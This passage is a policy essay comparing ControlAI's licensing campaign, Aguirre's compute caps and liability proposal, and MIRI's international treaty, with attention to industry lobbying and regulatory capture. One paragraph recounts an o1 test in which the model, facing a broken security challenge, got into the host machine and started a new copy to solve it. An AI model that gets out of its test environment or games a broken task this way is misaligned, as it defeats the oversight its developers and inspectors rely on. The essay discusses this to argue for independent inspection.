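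The two compute thresholds support each other. A data centre running at 10¹⁷ FLOP per second would need 10⁸ seconds, just over three years, to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Several small sites could share the work, but Miotti points out that slow connections between them would make this inefficient. He also wants to limit the total size of data centres, which would give inspectors something like the "breakout time" in nuclear arms control, the time a cheating country needs to build a bomb. Because better algorithms could make a small model dangerous, any model that outperforms human remote workers would also count as crossing the compute threshold.

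Internationally, a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would monitor computing power and check that member countries enforce the rules. A joint laboratory called GUARD would do research too risky for private companies and share the results with members once it had proved them safe. Miotti presents GUARD partly as a defence against concentrated power, because whoever controls such technology would gain enormous economic and military strength.

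### Independence from politicians and from companies

Miotti doesn't rely on companies to restrain themselves. He told the Future of Life Institute that everybody already has an incentive to avoid extinction, yet the companies keep building. He thinks competition would defeat good intentions, and that a company may profit in the short term by giving its AI more access to its systems. He sees a strong case for legal liability but also wants compulsory rules, with outside inspectors to decide whether a company has broken them.

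Miotti illustrated the need for inspectors with OpenAI's o1 model. In a test, OpenAI gave the model a computer security challenge that turned out to be broken. The model got into the machine that hosted the challenge, started a new copy and solved that one instead. People disagree about whether this counts as breaking out, and he doesn't want the developer to decide.

That is a clear demand for independence from companies, but it applies to inspections. For the regulators themselves, *A Narrow Path* specifies "adequate independence from political decision-making". Their powers would include stopping training runs, permanently revoking licences and, in extreme cases, dissolving a company and auctioning its assets. Independence from politicians would help a regulator use these powers against a company that ministers favour, but it would not help if the regulator's own staff hoped to work for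 the company.

The American brief proposes that the president nominate commissioners for staggered terms and the Senate confirm them, with neither party holding more than a bare majority. ControlAI compares this structure to that of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Staggered terms should prevent one president from replacing every commissioner at once, but they offer less protection than they appear to. In March 2025 Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, which has a similar structure.

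ControlAI would take the agency out of the Department of Commerce, though it accepts in a footnote that Congress might leave it there or move it to another department. Its British brief proposes an "independent AI regulator under the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology". A regulator under a department can still make its own decisions, but the law would have to protect that independence.

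The funding proposal is riskier. ControlAI suggests that the American agency could live on fees from the companies it regulates, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) partly does, to "align incentives" and make regulators act promptly. Fees would make the agency less dependent on Congress, but a frontier AI regulator might get most of its income from half a dozen companies, whereas the FDA collects from many drug makers. Prompt action is also mainly what applicants want. The FDA renegotiates its fee programmes with drug makers every five years, and the agreements set target times for reviewing applications. A levy that companies had to pay whether or not they received a licence would be safer, and ControlAI could adopt one without changing the rest of its plan.

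An AI Security Board would define the thresholds and could order shutdowns. Its expert staff would also consult industry, the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon. ControlAI adds a scientific advisory group from universities such as MIT and Stanford, which counters industry influence by giving the regulator expertise from outside the companies. None of the American, British or general versions of the brief restricts officials' shareholdings or their later employment in the industry.

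The plan's best protection may be that it puts the burden of proof on developers. A developer needs permission before it trains a large model, so the model stays untrained if the regulator does nothing. The Federal Election Commission's missing quorum helped anyone who wanted to avoid enforcement, but empty seats would not help a company waiting for a licence. The company would have to get officials to act in its favour, which is harder and more visible than keeping them from acting. Application licences are an exception, since ControlAI proposes automatic approval for products without significant capability upgrades.

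All this assumes a country where an agency can defy the government. In China, regulators work within Party-led ministries, and local officials are promoted for delivering growth. During the clean-air campaign of 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported factory emissions until Beijing sent its own inspectors. International inspections would probably do more good there than promising a regulator independence.

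### The Direct Institutional Plan

To campaign for these measures, ControlAI first designs policies, then informs every relevant person in the democratic process, including lawmakers, civil servants and journalists, and tries to convince them to take a public position. Individual countries would legislate first and then press for a treaty. ControlAI calls the plan so simple that it is obvious, and invites anyone to carry it out independently.

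In *Designing the DIP*, ControlAI says an effective plan should be strategic, public, scalable and democratic. A plan is strategic if its success would solve the whole problem. ControlAI criticises organisations that test AI models for danger, such as METR, for passing on their results and hoping that a government or company will act. It argues that such plans assume that the "trickiest and most important part, will be done by someone else".

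This criticism is fair and partly applies to the Direct Institutional Plan. An informed lawmaker still has to vote for a law that the companies oppose, and a regulator then has to enforce it for 20 years. Unlike METR, ControlAI takes responsibility for getting the law passed, but its four properties don't include the ability to withstand organised opposition.

*Designing the DIP* does discuss influence through personnel, but it criticises a charitable funder. ControlAI objects that Open Philanthropy funded organisations that placed advisers in the Commerce Department, Congress and the White House, while people close to the funder helped found Anthropic. It argues that this concentrates power in a small, unelected group. The same argument would support strict rules on who may work for an AI regulator and where they may work afterwards.

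Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, estimate that $50 million a year would give ControlAI a concrete chance of securing an international prohibition within a few years. The title of an online discussion of the article, *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, puts that chance at 10%. According to a footnote to the estimate, the probabilities were reached "mostly by gut feeling". One commenter complained that nothing in the article showed why the true figure wasn't ten or a hundred times lower.

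Miotti has said that the estimate already allows for "increased, adversarial lobbying by frontier AI corporations". He expects these companies to lobby harder as they approach superintelligence, and doubts that a well-funded ControlAI would have much effect on this. As evidence, he cites the growth in AI lobbying, Leading the Future's election fund and Anthropic's political donations. ControlAI therefore does recognize industry opposition as an obstacle.

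Miotti's estimate is a gut feeling, so we can't tell how much weight Miotti gave to the lobbying. If the chance would be 12 percent without any opposition from the companies, ControlAI should spend nearly everything on briefings. But if it would be 50 percent, weakening the companies' hold on politicians would do far more good than another hundred meetings.

Miotti's other reasoning suggests he leans towards briefings. He calls lack of awareness the current bottleneck and expects each lawmaker who signs to make the next meeting easier to get. Staff in Canada, Germany and the United States could begin by pointing to dozens of supporters in Britain. He also expects new staff to do as well as the first ones, who had no insider networks and little or no experience in policy.

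### What 125 signatures show

The British campaign began in December 2024 and won over 20 supporters in its first three months. By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed ControlAI's statement, according to an evaluation by lgonza and a co-author. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and the rest sat in the devolved legislatures. With about three staff working on Parliament, ControlAI held more than 160 meetings, including one with the prime minister's office. Of the politicians it met who did not already support the campaign, about 48.5 percent then signed.

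The campaign also led to two debates in the House of Lords. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI helped draft the amendment, and 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. The Commons had not considered the amendment by May.

The work is at an earlier stage elsewhere. In about nine months, one ControlAI staff member met 100 Canadian lawmakers, which led to several hearings, and a team equivalent to slightly more than one full-time employee briefed 18 members of the US Congress and staff in over 90 offices. ControlAI has drafted bills for Britain and the United States, and Miotti has since shared news of a first American bill to ban superintelligent AI.

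lgonza and the co-author compared the British campaign with eight others and placed its speed of recruitment at or near the top. Zero Hour, a climate campaign that they consider its closest equivalent, gained about 45 parliamentarians a year, roughly half ControlAI's rate. Both evaluators belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded, and ControlAI commented on their draft. They disclose all this, and much of their data on the campaign comes from ControlAI itself.

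Their comparison is less flattering to ControlAI if it counts only MPs, who matter most for passing laws. ControlAI had about 46 after 16 months. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on leaving the European Union, signed up 87 in about 12 months, so it recruited MPs around two and a half times as fast. But the Pledge had a wealthy chairman, sympathetic newspapers and 61 percent public support before it started, while hardly any politician had heard of ControlAI's subject. ControlAI's result is still impressive for such a small team.

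The evaluation can't establish that signatures lead to laws, as its writers acknowledge. It also doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of the people who used it, which the writers hope to do by studying other groups that try the plan. It is unclear how many politicians would have changed their minds anyway. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, ControlAI itself gives some credit to outside events, including harms from AI that are becoming harder to ignore.

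### Whether informed lawmakers will oppose the industry

The British statement says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and calls on the government to deliver "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". It doesn't mention a ban, a licence or a compute threshold. A Labour MP who signs is asking a Labour government to keep its promise, which almost nobody objects to. lgonza and the co-author class this as a high level of commitment, but that seems generous for a statement that names no bill. In October 2011, 81 Conservative MPs defied their party's instructions to vote for a referendum on Europe, but ControlAI's supporters haven't faced a comparable vote.

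ControlAI and the companies also talk to different people. The evaluation counted at least 530 meetings on AI between ministers and the AI industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. At the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), industry voices outnumbered all others by nearly nine to one. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, compared with 28 for everyone outside industry combined. As the evaluation notes, meeting companies is part of a minister's job and doesn't prove undue influence. But ministers decide which bills get time in the Commons, and a minister would hold the emergency power in Sobel's amendment. ControlAI's British brief would place the new regulator under DSIT.

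Tobacco is a discouraging precedent, which Miotti discusses along with industry lobbying in a later interview, Future of Life Institute's *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence*. The US surgeon general reported in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, but Congress didn't give the FDA authority over tobacco until 2009. For most of those 45 years, legislators knew that cigarettes were deadly, so more briefings would hardly have helped.

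The most encouraging precedent in the evaluation is the Big Ask, the Friends of the Earth campaign for a binding British climate law. It started in 2005, and the Climate Change Act became law three and a half years later. The organisers collected signatures from 412 MPs, but they also built a coalition of over 100 groups and got about 200,000 people to write to their representatives, so an MP who ignored the issue could expect to hear about it from voters.

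ControlAI has begun to build something similar. Its mailing list has more than 200,000 subscribers, about a quarter of them in Britain, and subscribers have sent over 10,000 emails to politicians. The evaluators credit those emails with only five to ten of the 125 signatures, so nearly all the rest came from persuasion without much pressure from voters. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites polling which found that 89 percent of Britons want an independent AI regulator with real enforcement powers, and 84 percent worry that the government puts the tech industry ahead of public safety. But MPs know that many of these people may never vote on the issue.

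### Where the plan would fail first

If the companies block the plan, they will probably do so when supporters ask a government to turn their statement into a bill. In Britain, ministers can decline to act no matter what backbenchers sign. In the United States, party leaders can keep a bill from reaching a vote, and the president can veto one that passes. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that once a major government like the American one decides to do something, "it gets done". Even if he is right, the companies can concentrate on preventing that decision.

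A licensing bill would probably start to weaken during negotiations over its text. New York's RAISE Act lost its ban on deploying dangerous models after the legislature passed it, and a licensing bill could similarly keep its regulator but lose the power to refuse a licence. If that power survived, the companies could ask the AI Security Board to raise the 10²⁵ threshold.

Under redirection, the first failure would come when the regulator awards training licences. Established developers already have the staff to write long risk plans, and newcomers may not. The outright prohibitions limit this danger, since even a favoured company could not lawfully get a licence for superintelligence. GUARD is more exposed because it would be allowed to do research that private companies could not, and it would need experienced people, most of whom work for frontier developers. A government could favour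 one company by choosing who runs the laboratory.

However, officials can bargain with individual companies without a licensing law. Reddy's *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* describes how the US government used its voluntary system of June 2026 to shape the release terms of two of the most powerful models within weeks. A statute with published criteria would at least make favouritism easier to spot.

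Blocking is the most immediate of the three threats, because companies have no licensing law to weaken or redirect yet. ControlAI's best reply is that politicians can't resist companies over a danger they have never heard of. Almost half of the uncommitted politicians it met signed afterwards, so ignorance was an obstacle for many of them. Support from several parties should also last longer than support from one. The Conservative Environment Network, for example, fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 after the 2024 election.

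A critic in *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* described the disagreement as mistake theory versus conflict theory. Mistake theorists blame bad policy on error, which information can correct, while conflict theorists blame it on opposing interests, which information can't resolve. ControlAI does not side entirely with mistake theory. In the same discussion, Miotti agreed with another writer that "only a strong public movement driving government regulation" could solve the problem. Such a movement would be a countermeasure to industry opposition. ControlAI's emails and public campaigns are a start, but its measured success so far is in persuading politicians one at a time.

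The movement would also have to continue after winning a ban, because the companies would have 20 years in which to ask for a higher threshold. Miotti recognises that a ban needs continued vigilance and that somebody must maintain the institutions that enforce it. But he would be content for ControlAI to wind down after winning, and leaves open whether it or a new organisation should do the later work.

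## Keep the Future Human: compute caps and liability against corporate incentives

ControlAI's plan needs a regulator that can refuse a licence. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre also wants one but doubts it will arrive in time. He therefore adds strict liability, which would let courts make dangerous development expensive while governments are still setting up an agency. Aguirre is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on the dangers of AI, but the essay gives his own views rather than the institute's. He would also support ControlAI's more centralised approach, though he thinks it needs even more political will than his plan does.

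### Why the companies race

Companies say openly that they build AI to raise productivity and make profits. Aguirre thinks they are less open about the main attraction of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is that it could replace workers one for one. The world economy produces about $100 trillion a year, and a large part of that is spent on labour, so a company that captured even a fraction of this spending would earn trillions. A customer who would never pay thousands of dollars a year for a productivity tool might gladly pay that to avoid paying a salary. Aguirre says companies and investors discuss this freely in private.

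Keep the Future Human estimates that by early 2025 AI companies were spending several times the cost of the Apollo programme. Goldman Sachs expected about a trillion dollars of spending on AI data centres within a few years. Private investment in AI overtook public investment around 2018 or 2019, and the paper argues that researchers have since lost control of the field to companies. Small developers depend on the same corporate money. Amazon, for example, backs Anthropic.

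Competition then keeps any one company from stopping, because its rivals would carry on. A later mathematical model of the race, described in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, leads to a similar conclusion. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors assume that firms see enormous value in being first to AGI, and that a firm cannot spend the same resources on both speed and safety. In the model, strong competition makes the race riskier. This result follows from the assumptions and isn't evidence of how real firms behave, but it suggests that breaking up a leading developer could backfire.

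Aguirre names industry opposition as an obstacle. He writes that AI corporations "fight tooth-and-nail against any substantial regulation", and that special interests have often captured governments. To explain why an advanced AI might seek power, he compares it to corporations, which acquire political influence to weaken regulation and undermine research that shows their products to be harmful.

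He also answers the objections he expects from companies. He observes that they often say they favour reasonable regulation but nearly always oppose any particular rule, such as California's SB 1047. He answers the claim that it is too early to regulate by pointing out that the EU's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law. He thinks good regulation changes the direction of innovation rather than the amount. He calls the argument that America must not fall behind a shield against any constraint. Meta used that argument while defending the open release of its best models, which would make them available to America's rivals.

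These are good answers, but a company with trillions at stake won't give up because it has lost an argument. Aguirre sometimes writes as if the problem were a misunderstanding. He finds it baffling that a venture capitalist would want superintelligence, which would "eat all of the startups as a snack". But an investor who already owns part of the company building it has an obvious reason to want it.

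The companies' public position has changed since Aguirre wrote. In September 2026 the heads of several frontier developers called for a pause, according to *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) by Fight for the Future. The digital rights group believes them about the danger but doesn't trust them to regulate themselves. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) rejects the theory that such warnings are a ploy for regulatory capture, partly because the same people gave them before they had AI companies. Alexander is probably right that they mean it. But Aguirre's explanation of the race applies equally to sincere executives, as long as they are competing, and a company gives up much less by calling for a pause than by supporting a numerical cap.

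### What the caps and tiers would forbid

Aguirre wants to prevent AI that combines strong autonomy, generality and intelligence, which he writes as "A-G-I". A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out tasks with many steps without significant human oversight, strong generality if it can do things nobody specifically trained it to do and learn new ones, and strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it performs best. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and GPT-4 was general but neither autonomous nor expert. A system with all three properties could replace a person outright. Companies could keep building most other kinds of AI, which he calls Tool AI.

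The first of his four measures is compute accounting. A standards body would define how to count computation, and developers would report every model above 10²⁵ FLOP in training or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second in use. A small model trained on the output of a large one would inherit the large one's total, so a company couldn't avoid the count by releasing a smaller model. However, the computation used to train trial models that people choose to discard doesn't count towards the total of the one they keep, and a developer could exploit that.

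The second measure is a pair of compute caps. No model's output could depend on more than 10²⁷ FLOP in total, and no system could run faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Aguirre roughly estimates that OpenAI's o3 needed about that speed to solve a set of puzzles as fast as a competent person, so the speed cap would have held a system like o3 to roughly human pace. The cap on total compute was higher than the total for any model that existed in March 2025, so imposing it then would have interfered with the companies' plans but not with anything they were already selling.

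Enforcement would rely on chips. Only ASML makes the machines that etch the most advanced ones, TSMC manufactures the vast majority, and a handful of companies design them. Chips could be designed to work only in approved clusters, or to stop after a certain amount of computation until a "governor" sent new permission.

Liability is the third measure, and tiered regulation is the fourth. A system weak in all three properties would face no requirements. A system strong in two would need registration before training, then independent audits and an approved safety case before release. For full A-G-I, a national authority would have to approve a safety plan before training began. The tiers would prohibit only models above the caps, until an international agreement lifts the caps.

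Aguirre describes the package as a prohibition on AGI, but his tiers would let a developer build AGI below the caps with official approval. He concedes that caps are a blunt tool, unlikely to prevent dangerous AGI unless they are quite low. Much of the prohibition therefore depends on whether officials can reject a very rich company's safety case.

### How a liability case would work

Suppose an AI agent that a shipping firm uses to cut costs breaks into a hospital's computers and shuts them down for a week. Aguirre never specifies who may sue. Under ordinary American law, the hospital and any patients who were harmed could. State attorneys general can also sue under consumer-protection law. Eight sued OpenAI in October 2026 over claims that ChatGPT harms minors, as Hashim and Irwin reported. Aguirre's stricter rule would apply to the system's creator and host, but not to the end user, in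 this case the shipping firm.

Under the usual fault-based rule, the hospital would have to prove that the developer was careless, which is difficult when nobody fully understands why the system acted as it did. Aguirre proposes that the law treat A-G-I as "abnormally dangerous", as it already treats explosives and wild animals. The hospital would need to show that the system caused the damage and how much the damage cost, and the developer couldn't escape liability by proving it had been careful. Liability would also be joint and several, so the hospital could collect the whole sum from either the developer or the host and leave them to divide it between themselves.

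Executives and board members would be personally liable only for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Aguirre proposes personal liability because lawsuits take years and probably end in sums that mean little to these companies. To prove gross negligence, the hospital would probably need internal documents, such as a warning that the chief executive read and ignored. Only a prosecutor could bring criminal charges, so the most frightening part of the deterrent again depends on officials who are willing to act.

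The developer's main defence would be a safe harbour that returns it to ordinary fault-based liability. It could qualify with a safety case showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable, if an agency or an agency-credentialed auditor approved the case. It could also qualify by staying below a compute threshold at least ten times lower than the caps, which means at most 10²⁶ FLOP for training. This second route would require only credible estimates of its computation, which a small company could afford to produce.

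A company choosing between a general, autonomous AI office worker and a narrow program for scheduling operating theatres would know that it could be held liable for harm caused by the first even if it had been careful. An insurer would presumably charge much more to cover the general product. The safe harbour would therefore make narrower products cheaper to sell, without officials having to ban anything.

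Aguirre also wants judges to be able to halt dangerous work before anyone is hurt, but he doesn't specify who could ask them to. Federal courts normally require a plaintiff to show an actual or imminent injury, and someone who fears superintelligence in three years would struggle to do that. The Clean Air Act of 1970 lets private citizens sue a polluter that breaks its emission limits. A similar clause could let citizens help enforce a compute cap, though they would still have to show an injury.

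Liability works poorly against the largest risks because a company can't pay more than it has. If a developer worth $1 trillion takes a 1 percent risk of causing $100 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $1 trillion, but the developer's expected loss is only $10 billion because it can lose at most its own value. Liability won't stop the developer if the gamble is likely to earn it more than that, and if humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit. Aguirre acknowledges that liability is "not the right mechanism for preventing large-scale risk" and wants regulation to prevent it instead.

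### Courts and the legislatures behind them

Tobacco is a discouraging precedent for ControlAI but a more hopeful one for liability. State attorneys general began suing tobacco companies in 1994, long before the FDA could regulate cigarettes. Four years later the companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. The litigation also brought out internal documents about what the companies had known. But individual smokers had been suing since the 1950s and won almost nothing for four decades.

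Private claimants can succeed where a regulator has failed because their incentives are different. In Stigler's example, each driver lost too little from oil quotas to study them. Someone who has lost a business or a child has reason to pursue a company for years, and a lawyer working for a share of the damages has reason to help. Megan Garcia didn't need an agency's permission to sue an AI chatbot company after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Hers was the first American lawsuit against such a company, according to Hardin (2026), in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*.

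A company also has to persuade many judges, few of whom hope to work for it later. But money can influence courts too. In 2004 a coal executive spent $3 million to help elect a judge to West Virginia's highest court, and the judge later voted to overturn a $50 million verdict against the executive's company.

Aguirre's liability proposal still depends on politicians. American judges themselves developed the doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities, for work such as blasting, and could in principle extend it to AI, but that would be slow and uncertain, so he wants legislation. He thinks it could pass quickly, because developers are already liable for some harms and a statute could settle the principle before detailed standards are written. But the companies would understand what strict liability could cost them, and they could fight that bill as hard as any other.

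A legislature can also take liability away. After more than 30 American cities and counties sued gun manufacturers, Congress passed a law in 2005 that blocked most such cases. In 1957 it limited what the nuclear industry would have to pay after an accident, because companies wouldn't build reactors without a limit. AI developers could ask for similar protection, and a government that wanted their investment might grant it.

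In the United States, liability is mostly a matter of state law, so federal preemption is a threat. Depending on its wording, a federal law could override any strict liability statutes that states had passed. But liability is harder than regulation to weaken quietly. A captured agency can fail by doing nothing, while legislators who want to protect a company from lawsuits have to pass a law, which victims' families can campaign against.

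### What the Future of Life Institute added later

The institute has since paid more attention to lobbying than Aguirre did in the essay. Nearly seven weeks after he published it, the institute's policy director described three lobbying tactics to AI researchers in *The White House AI Action Plan* (Brakel, 2025). He said that companies distract officials with minor issues, such as a tax credit for training ventilation engineers, portray any regulation as surrender to China, and try to stop the states from acting. Brakel didn't find this surprising, since companies serve their shareholders. He urged researchers to point out the gap between what executives say about risk on podcasts and what their lobbyists say in Washington. That could embarrass a company that cares about its staff's opinion, but it would have little effect on an investor.

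In February 2026 the institute launched an advertising campaign for AI regulation in five states, with a budget of up to $8 million. Hardin presents the campaign as an answer to the industry's super PACs. One of them, Leading the Future, spent slightly more than $8 million against Alex Bores alone.

The coalition the institute helped assemble may be more useful than the advertising. According to Hardin's *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026), it includes teachers' and actors' unions and evangelical leaders, and its individual supporters range from Steve Bannon to Susan Rice. Organised groups like these have members, money and a reason to keep paying attention, which Stigler thought the general public lacks. The statement they support, Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that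 it is safe and the public strongly supports it, but it does not include a compute cap or any figure in FLOP.

The declaration strengthens the essay's proposals on liability. It would let people sue over harms that take years to emerge, and it calls for criminal penalties for executives responsible for systems that cause catastrophic harm. It also corrects a weakness in the essay, where Aguirre suggests that company consortia, working with agencies and nonprofits, should develop the standards that define terms such as "narrow" and "passive", and even how courts should interpret liability. This would give companies an excellent opportunity to weaken the rule. The declaration demands independent standards and no "undue influence" by AI companies "over rules that govern them". The principle is right, but the declaration includes no mechanism to enforce it, such as a limit on officials' later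 employment.

Aguirre now puts more emphasis on the state's power to refuse the release of a model. When Trump set up voluntary testing of frontier models in June 2026, Aguirre called it a step in the right direction but asked for a mandatory review that could block a release (Future of Life Institute, *FLI President on the White House Executive Order*, 2026). OpenAI's blueprint would not give the state this power.

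### Enacting the caps and keeping them

In Aguirre's example, the caps begin with a request from the US executive branch. This avoids Congress, but it makes the president the first person companies need to persuade. Trump's order on voluntary AI testing shows how little persuasion that may take. He postponed it in May 2026, after Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had joined David Sacks in opposing it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026). OpenAI reportedly supported the order, and Trump eventually signed it. But a request to stop training would cost the companies far more than voluntary testing.

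Aguirre answers the economic pressure by arguing that Tool AI would still be an enormous industry, with plenty of demand for chips. That may be true, but investors would compare it with the industry they had expected. If the largest rewards would come from replacing human labour, as he argues, an effective cap would remove much of what they invested in. He also plays down the effect on chip makers, because AI hardware is a small part of most of their businesses, but he makes an exception for Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used for training.

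If a president imposed the caps by executive order, the next one could revoke them, as Aguirre notes happened to the reporting requirement in the 2023 executive order on AI. A statute would be harder to repeal, but someone would still have to keep lowering the cap as algorithms became more efficient. He cites a study in which the computation needed for a given performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, after three years a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would achieve what once took more than 10²⁸. If the regulator did nothing, the cap would therefore weaken, whereas under ControlAI's licensing system a large model would go untrained.

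The hardware controls could be redirected to favour particular companies. The governor of the chips can switch off a company's models by withholding permission, and Aguirre notes that by default the governor would be the company that sold the chips. Nvidia could then have power over every developer that buys from it, including those it has invested in and their rivals. If the government took over the role, it could favour one developer by answering its requests faster. Aguirre describes a good technical safeguard: requiring signatures from several governors before a chip continues. This would work as long as no single company or ministry influenced enough of them to control the decision.

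One of his remedies for concentrated power could make the caps harder to maintain. He suggests that governments tax AI companies, invest some of the money in the companies' shares and pay dividends to the population. This would spread the profits more fairly, but it would also give every citizen a financial reason to oppose a lower cap.

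## MIRI's treaty: an agreement for governments already convinced

Aguirre's example starts with a request from the American executive branch to American companies. Scher and colleagues, from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, think a pause by the United States alone would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. The agreement they published in November 2025 would therefore bind both the United States and China, which would then press other countries to join. It would cost AI companies far more than Aguirre's caps, but the text contains very little about how those companies might respond.

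### What the agreement would stop

Companies already sell many models that were trained with more than the agreement's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 used about three times that much, and between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit by mid-2025. Companies could keep running these models, so people could still use the version of ChatGPT that existed when the agreement took effect. But companies could hardly improve them, because the agreement limits any further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP.

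A developer training a new model with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show international staff its training code and data and use only techniques from an approved list. Training could not begin until an American and a Chinese inspector, both at the data centre, had approved it in writing.

Enforcement relies on frontier training needing thousands of expensive chips. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have 120 days to register the chips and put them in a facility open to inspectors. At half their top speed, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, 16 H100s would reach 10²² FLOP in a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴. A small unregistered cluster would therefore be of little use for prohibited training. In registered facilities, inspectors could watch power use and network traffic, or slow the connections between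 groups of chips, which must exchange data constantly to train a large model but not to answer users' questions.

Better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of about three each year, so controlling chips isn't enough. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that makes general AI more capable or much cheaper to train. They would restrict the design of faster or more efficient AI chips too, which is most of what Nvidia's engineers do. Nvidia could still sell its existing designs, but the two governments could limit how many chips the world produces each year.

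A Coalition Technical Body would run all this, deciding which research to ban and which only to monitor. An Executive Council would oversee it, with the United States and China as its only members at first. The council would act only when both agreed, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. If a country developed superintelligence anyway, the treaty would let the others respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or air strikes.

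### The treaty that came with the book

The agreement reuses the thresholds of MIRI's earlier *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which gives more power to a central agency than the agreement does. The draft treaty is on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a September 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. Under the draft treaty, a council of 15 countries would oversee the agency and decide most questions by majority vote. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a seat, and the other ten members would be elected.

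The two texts also differ in what happens when officials don't respond. Under the book's draft, a developer may start a training run between the two thresholds if the agency hasn't replied within 30 days, although the agency can extend the deadline as often as it needs to. Under the November agreement, the developer has to wait for both signatures. A company dealing with an understaffed agency would much prefer the book's earlier rule.

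Both texts are for governments already convinced of the danger. MIRI offers the book's draft as a text governments could implement "if they recognized the dangers" and wanted to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Members of both houses of Congress had asked for legislative proposals, but MIRI did not expect the treaty to pass soon. MIRI wrote it for a time when world leaders "have woken up", after which ratification might not be so hard. Supporters would therefore have to win the domestic political fight before Article I applied to anyone.

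Neither text mentions lobbying, which is a reasonable choice of scope for the articles of a treaty. Arms-control treaties don't normally include advice on winning votes, and MIRI admits that its staff are not policy experts. Scher and colleagues want an agreement that is ready for when the political will exists.

But the November agreement also has two appendices on how to reach it, where the omission is harder to excuse. In one, Scher and colleagues list steps that governments could take now, such as tracking chips, training inspectors and putting the White House in charge of AI strategy. None of the steps would limit the companies' influence over officials. One of them, a public-private partnership to develop chips that can report on or restrict their own use, could increase that influence, because it would give companies a part in designing the equipment used to police them.

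### Where the political will would come from

In mid-2025, neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. Scher and colleagues attribute this lack of political will mostly to a lack of understanding. They believe that leaders would act if they understood the risk, and that even a 10 percent chance of extinction should be enough. In their announcement of the agreement, they said they expected awareness of the risk to grow.

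MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, gives a slightly fuller answer. States often lack the will for a policy "right up until" they suddenly have it, and a crisis, a surge of popular support or better-informed policymakers could each create that will. Of these, only popular support would directly threaten a politician who sided with the companies, though some crises may also weaken the companies' influence. The summary is closer to a reason for hope than a strategy, because it doesn't explain how to produce any of these developments.

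Scher and colleagues, like Aguirre, think competition keeps worried developers from stopping. A treaty that stopped every developer at once would solve that problem, and the executives who called for a pause in September 2026 might welcome it. But competition doesn't explain opposition from investors who aren't worried, or from Nvidia, which sells chips to all the competitors and would lose customers if they stopped together.

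Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier draft, addressed the size of the industry more directly. He noted that governments own nuclear weapons, whereas private companies develop AI. He also compared AI with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which countries agreed to phase out under the 1987 Montreal Protocol because they damaged the ozone layer. The CFC market was then worth about $10 billion, while Nvidia alone was worth $4 trillion when he spoke. This ratio of 400 exaggerates the difference because it compares a company's share value with a market's sales, but the AI industry is plainly the larger opponent.

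The CFC makers could also expect to sell substitutes. DuPont, the largest of them, resisted regulation for about a decade, then supported international limits in 1986, when it could expect to profit from replacing CFCs. The US Senate approved the Montreal Protocol by 83 votes to 0. The closest equivalent to those substitutes in MIRI's agreement is specialised AI for uses such as medicine and driving, which Scher and colleagues want to encourage, but investors who paid for AI that could do any job are unlikely to consider that a fair exchange.

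### What chip owners would lose and gain

Chip owners would fare better than developers. A company with a large data centre would keep it and continue using it for permitted work, under inspection. Owners of smaller clusters would have to move them into bigger facilities but could use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments could also buy chips or offer cheap electricity to owners who cooperate. If the American government had to seize chips, Scher and colleagues expect it to use eminent domain, the power to take private property for public purposes, and so have to compensate the owners.

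The treaty's compensation scheme would pay companies for their hardware, but much of a frontier developer's value lies in models it hasn't trained yet. American courts rarely order compensation when a regulation reduces only what a business expects to earn. The shareholders with the most to lose would therefore get little compensation and have strong reason to oppose the treaty.

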